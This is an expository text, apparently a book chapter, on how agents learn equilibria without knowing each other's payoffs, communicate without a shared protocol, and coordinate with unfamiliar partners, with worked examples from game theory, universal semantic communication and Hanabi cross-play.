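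Σ_k q(k) R(k, j) = q(j) Σ_k R(j, k)

The player chooses its action probabilities so that, if probability moved between actions at rates given by the regrets, as much would flow into each action as out of it. For example, if the regret for playing A instead of B is 0.12 and the regret for playing B instead of A is 0.04, the player chooses A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. Its regrets then go to zero whatever the other players do, as long as their random draws in each round are independent of its own. The expected regret after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

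This guarantee protects an agent even when its partner is unfamiliar, but it ensures little coordination. Over any number of rounds, the other radio robot must have used at least one of the ten channels at least a tenth of the time. Staying on that channel would have produced a match that often, so a robot with low regret matches in at least about a tenth of the rounds. If two robots both keep their channel after a match and pick again at random after a mismatch, they soon match in every round, but only because each reacts as the other's rule requires.

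Players don't all have to use the same low-regret rule. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria exactly when every player's regrets go to zero. That condition assumes less about how the other agents work than a shared rule does, but an outsider can't check it by watching a black box, because calculating the box's regret requires knowing its payoffs.

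Even when it holds, the robots may coordinate badly. If both always choose channels at random, they would match in only a tenth of the rounds, but neither could match more often by favouring one channel, so this too is a correlated equilibrium.

### Searching for a Nash equilibrium

With random choices and some memory, uncoupled players can also find Nash equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied games played in separate rounds, where everyone sees everyone's actions. They began with pure equilibria, in which no player randomises. If players respond only to the latest round, no uncoupled rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. This game shows why:

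| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose C. In every cell, at least one player is already playing a best reply. That player must not switch, because it can't tell this game from one where the other player's payoffs make the same cell the only pure equilibrium. If neither player has chosen C, both would have to switch at once to reach the equilibrium, but at most one may. If just one has chosen C, the other is playing a best reply and doesn't switch. Players who start outside the equilibrium therefore never reach it.

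Remembering one more round removes the problem. A player repeats its action if every player made the same choice in the last round as in the round before, and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Until a joint action has occurred twice in a row, everyone keeps picking at random, so the players can reach the equilibrium together. Once they have played it twice in a row by chance, everyone keeps playing it. Each player treats the repetition as a signal to check its own payoff, and doesn't need to know whether the others are satisfied.

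Memory matters more than randomness here. Jaggard and colleagues constructed a deterministic uncoupled rule that uses the last three rounds and reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

If a game has only mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, players can approximate one by repeating a long cycle of actions. For example, a player would choose an action with an equilibrium probability of 0.6 in six of every ten rounds. In the 2006 construction, players choose actions at random until they happen to repeat a whole cycle exactly and each finds that its own actions in the cycle are close enough to a best reply.

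Completely uncoupled players need experiments as well, since they can't calculate what another action would have earned. In regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 2006, an agent chooses actions with the same probabilities for many rounds, occasionally trying each action as an experiment. If some action does clearly better than its usual play, the agent draws new probabilities at random. In trial-and-error learning, which Young introduced in 2009, an agent adopts an experiment that raises its reward, and starts a random search if its reward falls and stays low. In most games with a pure equilibrium, agents that all follow this second rule play a pure equilibrium in a large share of rounds, but they never stop experimenting.

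Babichenko found a limit to such methods in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012). According to *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026), he showed that no completely uncoupled rule can lead to pure equilibria in almost all the games that have them, although such rules can lead to approximate equilibria. Young's result is compatible with this because his agents play the equilibrium most of the time without settling on it permanently.

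All these search methods assume that every agent follows the method. In the two-round method, a single agent that changes its action every round would prevent any joint action from repeating, and the others would keep drawing forever.

### How long learning takes

A rule that works in many games can be very slow in an easy one. Suppose the radio robots see each other's channels and use the two-round method. They have to draw the same matching pair twice in a row, which takes k³ + k rounds on average when there are k channels. With ten channels, that is 1,010 rounds, while the rule that keeps a channel after a single match takes ten.

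For mixed equilibria, the wait can be impractically long. Suppose three players with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1 want to come within 0.2 of a best reply. A cycle of 60 rounds is long enough for the 2006 construction in every such game, but the chance that 60 rounds of random play exactly repeat the previous 60 is 1 in 8^60, or about 1 in 10^54. The proof guarantees that the players will succeed eventually, but not soon enough to be useful to someone building the robots.

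More players also make the search longer. If *n* robots choose between two channels at random and receive a reward only when all of them match, the chance of success is 1/2^(n−1) per round. Ten robots need 512 rounds on average, and thirty need about 537 million. Robots that see each other's channels could match much sooner, for example by moving to the more popular channel.

However, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that with *n* players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs at least 2^(cn) rounds in some games to reach even an approximate Nash equilibrium, where *c* is a positive constant. This holds for rules that use randomness, and even if a small fraction of the players may act arbitrarily. For two players with *N* actions each, the minimum number of rounds grows at least as fast as some positive power of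 *N*.

The cause is that each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs and can reveal them only through its actions. The number of rounds therefore depends on how much the players would have to communicate to find an equilibrium, and faster computers wouldn't reduce it. Players can check a proposed equilibrium with very little communication, since each only has to report whether its own part is good enough, but finding one may take an enormous amount.

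The bound concerns the hardest games and a fixed small margin of error, so it doesn't show that learning will be slow in a particular game, or that two agents with a few actions each will have trouble. Correlated equilibria also take much less communication to find. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that players with a fixed number of actions can compute one with communication that grows only as a power of *n*.

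### Rules that keep an internal state

The 2003 theorem assumes that only a player's strategy changes as the player learns. A higher-order rule also keeps an internal state, such as an estimate of how the player's payoffs are changing, which lets the player anticipate future payoffs. Earlier work by Shamma and others had shown that uncoupled players who anticipate in this way can learn the equilibrium of the same game that Hart and Mas-Colell used.

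Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to a wide range of games. In finite games, they considered equilibria where every player uses all its actions with positive probability and a regularity condition rules out other equilibria nearby. For each such equilibrium, some higher-order uncoupled rules lead to it from nearby starting points. They obtained a similar result for players who see only the rewards they actually receive.

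So each game can be learned by some uncoupled rule of this kind, but no single rule works for all games. Toonsi and Shamma constructed pairs of games, differing in which players affect one another, such that any rules that stably learn the mixed equilibrium of one game fail to do so in the other. A designer who fixes an agent's rule in advance would therefore need to know something about the games it will play, and that information may not be available with black boxes.

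Some of the successful rules are also unattractive. A sensible learner should settle on a best response if its payoffs stop changing. Toonsi and Shamma connect this property to a stable internal state, one whose fluctuations die down by themselves. They prove that players can learn some mixed equilibria only with unstable internal states, so a designer who insists on stable components must give up on those equilibria.

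### Equilibria that are bad for everyone

Learners that reach an equilibrium may still do badly. Suppose two players in a coordination game earn 2 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. Each starts with a random action, keeps it if it was a best reply to the other's action, and otherwise picks again at random. They are equally likely to settle on A or B, so half the time they earn only 1 each. They then keep choosing B, because B is the best reply to B.

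So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, found one advantage of mixed equilibria for uncoupled players who gradually adjust their strategies to raise their own payoffs. Under a broad class of learning rules, players who start near some mixed equilibria stay near them. If this stability holds throughout a small region around an equilibrium, no joint change of strategies within some neighbourhood of it would make every player better off.

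They also showed that players can learn these equilibria with smoothed best responses, in which a player favours its better actions but keeps some randomness and adjusts in small steps. With small enough steps, players who start nearby can get as close to the equilibrium as they like, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over *T* rounds. If a mixed equilibrium fails a weaker form of the stability condition, some of these rules can't learn it beyond a certain accuracy, however small the steps. So when players fail to learn a mixed equilibrium, it may be one that was bad for all of them.

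The result leaves out any part of a player's payoff that its own action can't change. Consider matching pennies with stakes of 1, where both players choose heads half the time at equilibrium and earn 0 on average. Suppose each player also receives 3 whenever the other chooses heads. Neither player's incentives change, so they learn as before and earn 1.5 on average. Both would do better if they always chose heads, with one earning 4 and the other 2, but a player learning from its own rewards has no reason to choose heads for the other's benefit.

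The prisoner's dilemma shows that equilibria in which every player has a single best action don't have even this limited protection. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates earns at least 1 less than it would have earned by defecting in that round. If it cooperates in a tenth of the rounds, its average regret is at least 0.1. Any player whose average regret goes to zero must eventually cooperate in almost no rounds, so two low-regret learners end up earning about 1 each per round, when they could have earned 3 by both cooperating. The regret calculation treats the other player's moves as fixed, so it omits anything an agent might gain by giving the other a reason to cooperate later.

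## Communicating without a shared language

An agent that learns from its own rewards at least has a known set of actions to choose from, but it may have no information about what to send another component when it needs help. Suppose an office program has to print documents on a printer with an unknown command language. The manual is missing, and the program can't read the printer's software. It can only send strings of bits and observe what happens.

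Claude Shannon's theory of communication deals with getting data intact through a noisy channel. It does not help here because it assumes that both ends have already agreed on a protocol. Without one, a printer can receive every bit correctly and still print gibberish. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked what two parties could achieve with no common language. Their example was an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob, but they also had printers in mind. When someone installs a printer driver, the common language comes from a third party who knows both machines, and Juba and Sudan wanted to do without that third party.

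Juba and Sudan asked what Bob wants from his conversation with Alice and whether he gets it. They did not require him to understand her as a translator would. If Alice used "left" for right and "clockwise" for counter-clockwise, and swapped all related words too, the two might talk sensibly forever without noticing the mismatch.

### User, server, world and referee

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this idea from one kind of goal to goals in general. In its model, a user wants something done and a server may be able to help. Everything else belongs to the world, or environment. When the goal is printing, this includes the paper in the printer and the source of the documents. In each round, the user, the server and the world receive the messages sent in the previous round, update their internal states and send new messages. A strategy is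 a rule for updating the state and choosing which messages to send.

A referee defines success by judging from the successive states of the world whether the user has achieved its goal. It need not tell the user its verdict. In the office, the world gives the user a document, the user sends bits to the printer, the printer produces a page, and the referee compares the page with the document. The goal of printing a document is therefore the same for every printer, whatever its command language. If the documents keep coming, the user achieves its goal when only a finite number of them come out wrong, so it can make some mistakes while it learns.

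A server is helpful if some user strategy would achieve the goal with it, whatever state the server and the world start in. For the printer, this means that a working driver could exist, even if nobody has written one. Juba and Sudan justified a similar condition with the example of Alice, who knows the right answer to every yes-or-no question but reverses some answers according to a secret list of coin tosses. Someone who knew the list could learn from her, but Bob has no way to discover it. She fails the condition because no single strategy works with her after every possible earlier conversation. A printer that changed its format after each page according to a secret list would also fail.

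### What feedback adds

Goldreich and colleagues use two simple printers to show that helpfulness is not enough. One prints each bit it receives, and the other prints the opposite bit. Both are helpful, because a user who knew which printer it had could send the right bits.

Without feedback, no strategy works with both printers. Whatever bit the user sends, the two printers print opposite bits, so one of them is wrong. If the user makes only finitely many mistakes with one printer, it makes infinitely many with the other. More computing power would not help, because the user observes the same thing with either printer.

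Suppose the user now learns from the world whether the last bit came out correctly. The user can then work with either printer by starting as if it had the first one and, if it learns of a mistake, reversing every bit it sends from then on.

Goldreich and colleagues call this ability sensing: the user can tell from its own observations whether it is achieving its goal. Formally, sensing is a yes-or-no function of the user's internal state. In the office, it could be a camera above the output tray and a program that compares each page with the document. It has to meet two conditions:

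- Safety: there is no lasting false report of success. If the user is failing, sensing eventually reports failure, whichever server in the class the user has met.
- Viability: for each helpful server, there is a suitable strategy with which sensing reports success, except perhaps during an initial period.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A function that always reports failure is safe, and one that always reports success is viable.

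A status message from the printer would not normally provide safe sensing. The user can't tell whether 0110 means "printed" or "out of paper", and a printer may produce a page of gibberish and then report that it has finished. The camera avoids both problems because its check does not depend on the printer's language.

Sometimes the user can check the server's answer without help. Suppose the user wants the factors of 8,051 but doesn't know how the server writes numbers. It can test an interpretation of the reply by multiplying the numbers that interpretation gives. It would accept an interpretation that gives 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051, and reject one that gives 82 and 97.

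Many problems have no such short check, but a user can sometimes question a server in a way that would very probably expose a wrong answer, which is called an interactive proof. Juba and Sudan used interactive proofs to show that a user with little computing power can get correct answers to the hardest problems in PSPACE from any sufficiently helpful server, without knowing the server's language. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the question's length. For problems outside PSPACE, every such user can end up with a wrong answer when working with some helpful server, provided that the possible servers include a version of each server in every language that a computer can efficiently translate to and from. The limit comes from what the user can check, since a server may have all the answers to a problem outside PSPACE.

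### The universal user

A universal user is a single strategy that achieves the goal with every helpful server in a given class. To print one document, it can work like this:

1. List all possible strategies. Each is a program, and a program is a finite string of bits, so the list can start with the shortest. Every driver that anyone could write for the printer is somewhere on it.
2. Run the first strategy for one minute. Then run the first two for two minutes each, the first three for three minutes each, and so on.
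3. Stop when sensing reports that the document has printed.

The time limits matter because some programs on the list run forever, and no general test can identify them in advance. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Brief Announcement*, credit Leonid Levin with running all candidates in parallel. If the fifth strategy works and takes 12 minutes, it finishes in the twelfth pass of the schedule above, after 566 minutes in total, unless another strategy succeeds sooner.

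For an endless series of documents, the user can work through a list of strategies one at a time. It gives each a grace period, in case earlier attempts have left the printer in an odd state, and then moves on as soon as sensing reports a failure. Safety means that sensing will eventually report a strategy that keeps failing, so the user either succeeds with an earlier strategy or reaches a suitable one. It then keeps the suitable strategy because viability means that sensing reports no failures after the grace period. If sensing can give false alarms, the user returns to earlier strategies from time to time, for example in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3.

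The user needs only a way to sense whether it has achieved its goal, a channel to the printer, and a list that contains a suitable strategy. It may end up with a driver quite unlike the manufacturer's and still have no model of what happens inside the printer. The fallback wrapper for the block-stacking programs worked similarly, but it had ten programs to try, while the universal user has infinitely many.

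### Doing without sensing

A user that must print one document and then stop needs sensing. If a universal user stops only when the document has printed, it already has a form of sensing, because its decision to stop reliably indicates success.

Goldreich and colleagues found that some goals involving an endless series of tasks need no feedback at all. Suppose the office needs one good copy of each document and doesn't care about spoiled pages. The user can list the possible formats and send the first document in the first format, the second in the first two, the third in the first three, and so on. If the seventh format is right and prints properly no matter what was sent before it, only the first six documents can fail. The user never finds out which copy was good, so somebody else has to pick it out of the tray.

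Sending a message in every format works only if the wrong messages are harmless. A program that had to order exactly one spare part couldn't do this, because two of the formats might be valid and the supplier would then ship two parts.

### The password lower bound

The universal user can take an impractically long time. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, and a printer driver is usually much longer than that. Goldreich and colleagues present the universal user as a proof that the task is possible, and say they do not recommend building it.

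They also proved that no cleverer method can avoid the long search in general. Suppose the printer ignores every message that doesn't begin with a *k*-bit password. It is still helpful, because a user who knew the password could print, but a user who doesn't know it may need 2^k attempts. At one attempt per second, trying every 20-bit password takes about 12 days, and every 40-bit password about 35,000 years.

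The proof compares the locked printer with a dead one. Until the user happens to send the right password, both are silent, so the silence gives the user no clue about what to try next. In *m* rounds it can test at most *m* passwords. If the password is random, the chance that the user has found it is therefore at most m/2^k. After 2^(k−1) rounds, the user has still failed in every round with a probability of at least one half, so the expected number of failures is at least:

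½ × 2^(k−1) = 2^(k−2)

Some password must be at least as bad as this average. The calculation counts every round without success as a failure. Goldreich and colleagues also allow rounds in which the referee gives no verdict. Their general bound is 2^((k−3)/2), which still grows exponentially, and it applies to any goal that the user can't achieve with a silent server.

Silence is an especially uninformative failure because it rules out only the password just tried. A garbled page can rule out many formats at once. If each page ruled out half the remaining formats, ten pages would be enough to find the right one among 1,024. Goldreich and colleagues conjectured that some natural classes of servers allow similar reductions in the number of attempts. They later cited work by Juba and Vempala that connects simple goals with on-line learning, in which a program makes predictions and corrects them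 one case at a time.

### Starting with likely protocols

A user with some idea of which formats are common can put them first on its list. It then loses little time if it guesses well, and it still reaches the right strategy eventually if it doesn't.

In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) worked out how much such expectations help. They pointed out that PostScript printers expect files that begin with "%!PS-Adobe". To a user who knows nothing about printers, these ten characters are as hard to guess as an 80-bit password, which has about 1.2 × 10^24 possibilities. But the printer's designer expected anyone who wrote a driver to know them, and did not choose them to keep anyone out.

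Juba and Sudan therefore describe a server partly by the users it is meant for. Let Q be a probability distribution over the user strategies that the server's designer has in mind, and P the user's own distribution over the strategies that a typical server might accept. Their agreement is the probability that they share:

α = Σ min(P(u), Q(u))

Here the sum runs over all user strategies *u*. For example:

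| Format | P, the user's expectation | Q, the designer's intention | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostScript | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PDF | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Plain text | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maker's own format | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agreement is 0.4. Juba and Sudan proved that a universal user can succeed in a time that grows only as a power of *T*/α, where *T* is the average time a strategy drawn from Q takes to print. They worked with computing problems but noted that the result extends to other goals.

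A rough calculation shows why. The average time under Q is *T*, so strategies that take longer than 2*T*/α have a total probability under Q of at most α/2. At least α/2 of the shared probability therefore belongs to faster strategies. If the user draws strategies at random from P and stops each after 2*T*/α, a draw succeeds with a probability of at least α/2. The user then needs at most 2/α draws on average, which take about 4*T*/α² in total. With α at 0.4 and *T* at one minute, that is 25 minutes. A user that doesn't know *T* or α can start with a short limit and gradually raise it.

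A user unsure which of two distributions better describes what is natural can also give each half the weight. Its agreement with the server is then at least half of what it would be with the better distribution alone.

Server designers can help by building servers that accept many protocols. Juba and Sudan give the example of a laptop's USB driver, which quickly identifies whether a new device is a printer or a memory stick and then uses the right instructions. They proved that one server can efficiently serve exponentially many user protocols if the users identify themselves in a way it can recognise. But someone still has to find a good P, and Juba and Sudan admit that this seems as hard as saying what makes a language natural. If the two distributions have nothing in common, α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

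### Irreversible mistakes and hostile servers

The universal user sends messages without knowing what they mean. One message might make the printer erase its software, after which no strategy would print anything. Such a printer does not count as helpful, because helpfulness requires a strategy that works from every state the printer can get into. The same is true of a server that permanently locks a user out after three wrong passwords. The theory gives no guarantee for these servers, although many real ones behave this way. It also assumes that the goal itself allows the user to succeed after any finite series of mistakes.

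Some precautions reduce the damage. If the user can reset the printer after each attempt, a bad command no longer affects later attempts. Goldreich and colleagues also show that it helps to practise on small cases, such as a one-line test page instead of a 300-page report. But a reset would not recover wasted paper or cancel an order that a supplier had already shipped.

A different risk is that a hostile server convinces the user that a failed job has succeeded. Safe sensing prevents this, and Goldreich and colleagues proved that sensing that is reliably safe with all helpful servers must be about as safe with hostile ones. Suppose a malicious printer can fool the user's camera. Someone could build a printer that behaves the same way when it receives short messages but prints properly when each message begins with a long enough string of zeros. That printer is helpful, because a user who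 added the zeros could print with it, but it would still fool a user who sends short messages. Sensing that fails with the malicious printer would therefore also fail with a helpful one.

However, sensing covers only what the user can check. A printer might produce a perfect page and also send a copy of the document to a competitor. If secrecy is part of the goal, the camera is no longer safe, because it indicates success when the user has failed. The user may have no way to detect the leak.

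The server may also have its own goals, such as getting paid. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) gives the general condition that the parties' goals must be verifiable and compatible. If a printer's owner refuses to let strangers print, a stranger can't change that by trying more message formats. Even once the parties share a language, the user still has to decide whether to believe statements it can't check.

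### Protocols that agents develop together

More recent research often uses "goal-oriented communication" for a different problem. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for sending only the information a task needs when bandwidth, energy or time is short. In one drone-control study it covers, filtering out redundant commands cut data transmission by more than 60 percent while keeping control effective. This reduces messages between machines that already know what a command means, but the office program doesn't know what a command means.

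The survey also covers protocols that agents learn through reinforcement learning, by adjusting their messages and actions together to do better at a shared task. These agents don't need their designers to give them a standard language, but the protocol they learn may be useless with agents they didn't train with. Suppose a camera robot must tell a gripper robot which of three boxes to open, using the signals 1, 2 and 3. Training can lead the pair to any of the six ways of assigning one signal to each box, since all six work equally well if both robots use the same one.

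A camera robot from one training run may not share a code with a gripper robot from another. If each run is equally likely to produce any of the six codes, the two robots' codes match completely only one time in six. On average, the gripper opens the right box a third of the time, no better than if it ignored the signals. Robots trained together can still score perfectly, so testing whether a learned protocol works with new partners requires pairing robots from separate training runs.

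The gripper could still treat the new camera robot as a printer with an unknown format. It has sensing if it can see whether it has opened the right box, and there are only six codes to consider. Each mistake rules out at least one code, so the gripper makes at most five mistakes before it uses the right one. As with the radio robots, this depends on the partner's behaviour, and it works if the camera robot keeps its code fixed.

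## Working with an unfamiliar partner

The gripper robot could work out an unfamiliar camera robot's code because it had many boxes to open and could see when it had opened the wrong one. Some partners meet only once, or must succeed on the first try. Two delivery robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor, or two purchasing programs that must place matching orders within the hour, have to choose before either has any record of how the other behaves.

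### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pick the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A pair that had practised together would settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0 and earn that amount every time. Strangers have no reason to prefer any one of the nine. If each picks among them at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Only the 0.9 lever has a unique payoff, so two strangers who both notice this can choose it and earn 0.9. Choosing it would still be better than picking randomly among the nine even if it paid only 0.12.

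Self-play, the usual way of training cooperative agents, never finds this answer. A learning program controls both players and adjusts their strategies together to raise their joint score. In the lever game, it settles on one of the nine levers, and which one varies randomly between training runs. Hu and colleagues trained agents this way in 30 separate runs. The agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

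Their alternative, other-play, uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. In other-play, the training program shuffles the partner's labels by a randomly chosen symmetry φ and looks for the strategies that score best on average over all the shuffles:

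max_π E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and J is their expected score. If both players plan to take lever 3, the shuffle can send the partner to any of the nine equal levers, so their expected score is 1/9. The shuffle doesn't change a plan to take the 0.9 lever, and agents from separate other-play runs all chose that lever.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the second can do no better than to use it too, and that no other pair of training rules with this property gives a higher score. The proof assumes that both players want the same outcome, that both know the game, and that its states and actions have no names the designers could use to coordinate. Someone must also supply a list of the game's symmetries. The designers don't need to see each other's code, but they do need the same principle for choosing. If an other-play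 agent is paired with a self-play agent, it will choose the 0.9 lever while its partner chooses one of the other nine.

### Focal points

Real levers usually have names, positions or colours. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had agreed only on the day. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to name the same side of a coin as an unseen partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Two people drawn from such a group would match about 76 percent of the time, although the payoffs don't favour heads.

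Schelling called an option a focal point if it stands out and each person expects it to stand out to the other. If people meet often enough and keep choosing it, it becomes a convention, and they can rely on what happened last time instead of guessing what will stand out to others.

Other-play deliberately ignores clues of this kind. If the levers had numbers painted on them, two people might both pull number 1 and earn 1.0, while two other-play agents would still settle for 0.9. But using the numbers only works if both players see the same numbers and give them the same importance. If one has a different lucky number, or a camera that reads the row from the other end, they will fail to coordinate.

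### Identical programs that need different roles

In the lever game, the players have to do the same thing. In other tasks, partners often have to do different things, and then even a perfect copy can be a bad partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. Such caution works well with human drivers, who take the opening, but two equally cautious cars get stuck.

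A simplified version is a tunnel five tiles long, with an agent at each end and a middle tile that holds only one of them. The agents have to swap ends. If both try to enter the middle tile at once, neither moves.

Suppose both agents run the same deterministic program, which always returns the same action for the same history of observations, and the tunnel looks the same from both ends. At the first step, both agents have seen the same thing, so they choose the same action. Whether they both advance and meet in the middle or both wait, their positions still mirror each other and their memories still match, so they choose the same action at every later step too. One can never go first while the other waits. A cleverer program doesn't help, because both agents learn the same thing from a blocked attempt.

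The agents need something that differs between them. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to enter or wait, they choose differently half the time, so they need two attempts on average. Serial numbers work faster, since the program can send the agent with the lower number first. But this is a convention, and a program from another author may send the higher number first. Hayler and colleagues asked language models to write programs to control both ends of the tunnel. Of the games played, 7 percent failed when one program ran both agents, and 17 percent failed when the two agents ran programs by different models.

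### Joining a team of strangers

Other-play fixes an agent's strategy before it meets anyone. An agent that will spend some time with its new partners can instead watch them and adapt. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build agents for this situation, which they called ad hoc teamwork. Their example is a cyclist who falls off in a park in a foreign country. Several bystanders want to help, but they don't know who has a phone, who knows first aid or who can run fast, and not all of them speak the same language.

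The challenge is to build one good newcomer without changing its teammates. To compare two candidates, Stone and colleagues proposed drawing a random task and a team that can do it competently, then replacing one random member with each candidate in turn. The candidate with the higher total score over many draws is the better ad hoc teammate for that kind of task and that pool of teammates. A team of programs trained together could win every match and still consist of poor ad hoc teammates.

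A good newcomer may have to teach by example. Stone and Kraus studied a teacher and a learner who take turns choosing among slot machines and share all the winnings. The teacher knows what each machine pays on average. The learner doesn't, and always plays the machine with the best average so far among those it can use. Suppose only the teacher can use machine A, which pays 10. Machine B pays 4 or 12 with equal probability, and machine C always pays 5. The learner has seen one payout of 4 from B and one of 5 from C, so it will keep playing C, even though B pays 8 on average.

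The teacher can't explain this, but the learner sees every payout. Playing B instead of taking the 10 loses the teacher 2 on average. Half the time, B pays 12, which raises the learner's average for B to 8. The learner then switches to B and earns 3 more per turn on average. The demonstration is worth about 1.5 for each turn the learner has left, so the teacher should take the 10 if one turn is left and play B if there are two or more. The teacher can work this out only because it knows exactly how the learner chooses.

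### Inferring a partner's type

The newcomer usually doesn't know how its partner chooses its actions. Stone and colleagues suggested giving the newcomer a set of tools, each suited to one class of teammates, and a way to recognise which class it has met. In the type-based method, the designer lists several possible types of partner in advance and gives each a prior probability. The agent updates these probabilities as it watches the partner act.

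Suppose a partner repeatedly goes left or right around an obstacle. Type 1 goes left 90 percent of the time and type 2 goes left 20 percent of the time, and the agent starts with equal odds. After it has seen the partner go left twice, Bayes' rule gives:

P(type 1 | two lefts) = (0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.81 / 0.85 ≈ 0.95

The agent now expects the partner to go left a third time with a probability of about 0.87. If the partner goes right instead, the probability of type 1 falls back to about 0.72, so the agent can easily correct an early mistake.

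This is fast because the designer has done most of the work beforehand. The agent only has to tell two known predictions apart, rather than learn to predict a partner from nothing, and it can have a prepared reply for each. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) cites a well-known version by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, called HBA, which treats the unknown partner as a player in a Bayesian game. The paper also points out that partners of the same type can differ, and that most methods train the reply to a type without considering which individuals of that type the agent is likely to meet. A second family of methods, according to *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024), compares what the agent sees now with its past experience to find the best action.

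### When the partner fits no type

Now suppose the partner strictly alternates, going left, right, left, right. Neither type describes it. After 20 moves, ten of them left, the odds of type 1 against type 2 are:

(0.9/0.2)¹⁰ × (0.1/0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

The agent is about 99.7 percent sure that its partner is type 2. It therefore expects its partner to choose left one time in five, however obvious the pattern is to an onlooker. If it has to choose the same side as its partner, it will always choose right and match only half the time. More evidence makes this worse because Bayes' rule compares the types only with each other, so a high probability for one type can just mean that the others fit even worse.

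Adding the missing type would solve the problem, even with a low starting probability. If the agent had given 1 percent to a partner that alternates and starts with left, that probability would be above 99 percent after ten moves. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a general result of this kind in 1993. They considered rational players in a repeated game who know their own payoffs and hold beliefs about the others' strategies. Each player's beliefs must give a positive probability to anything that can happen under the strategies the players actually use. A player can meet this condition by giving some weight, however small, to the other player's actual strategy. If the condition holds, the players' predictions of the rest of the game eventually become as accurate as one likes, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

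Black-box agents have difficulty meeting the condition because they don't know what their partner is. Allowing for a very broad range of strategies may not be enough. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, if both players can learn to predict an equally rich and varied set of strategies, then at least one player's best strategy, given its beliefs, lies outside the set that the other can learn to predict.

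Computing limits give an intuition for this, although Nachbar's theorem does not depend on them. Suppose each of two agents can predict any program that takes up to a second per move. To use that ability fully, an agent has to run many such programs before each move, which takes much longer than a second. Each agent therefore falls outside the set of programs that the other is built to predict. Agents may still learn about each other, but a designer can't guarantee it just by making the list of types long.

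Kalai and Lehrer's result also covers only the moves that players actually make. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B, and they have settled on B. One of them could try A once to see whether its partner will follow. A forgiving partner switches to A in the next round, while an unforgiving one breaks off contact for good. Until one of the agents tries A, both kinds of partner choose B in every round, so the agent cannot tell which kind it has by watching.

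With 100 rounds left, staying with B earns the agent 100. Trying A earns 198 with a forgiving partner and nothing with an unforgiving one. An agent that maximises its expected payoff would therefore try A even if it thought there was a 49 percent chance that its partner was unforgiving. Its estimate of that chance can come only from its designer or from experience with other partners. An agent that explores routinely, as many learning programs do, takes the same risk without estimating it.

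### Agents from separate training runs

The standard test of how agents work with an unfamiliar partner is cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. Researchers have used it most with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Two players build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Each sees the other's cards but not its own, so they depend on hints. A hint names one colour or one number and marks every card in the partner's hand that fits. Because hints are scarce, players who train together learn to give them extra meanings.

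Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The base method, SAD, was then the strongest form of self-play for this game. They added other-play to it by shuffling the colours, and in some versions also trained the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. The average scores were:

| Training method | With the partner from training | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
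| Self-play (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

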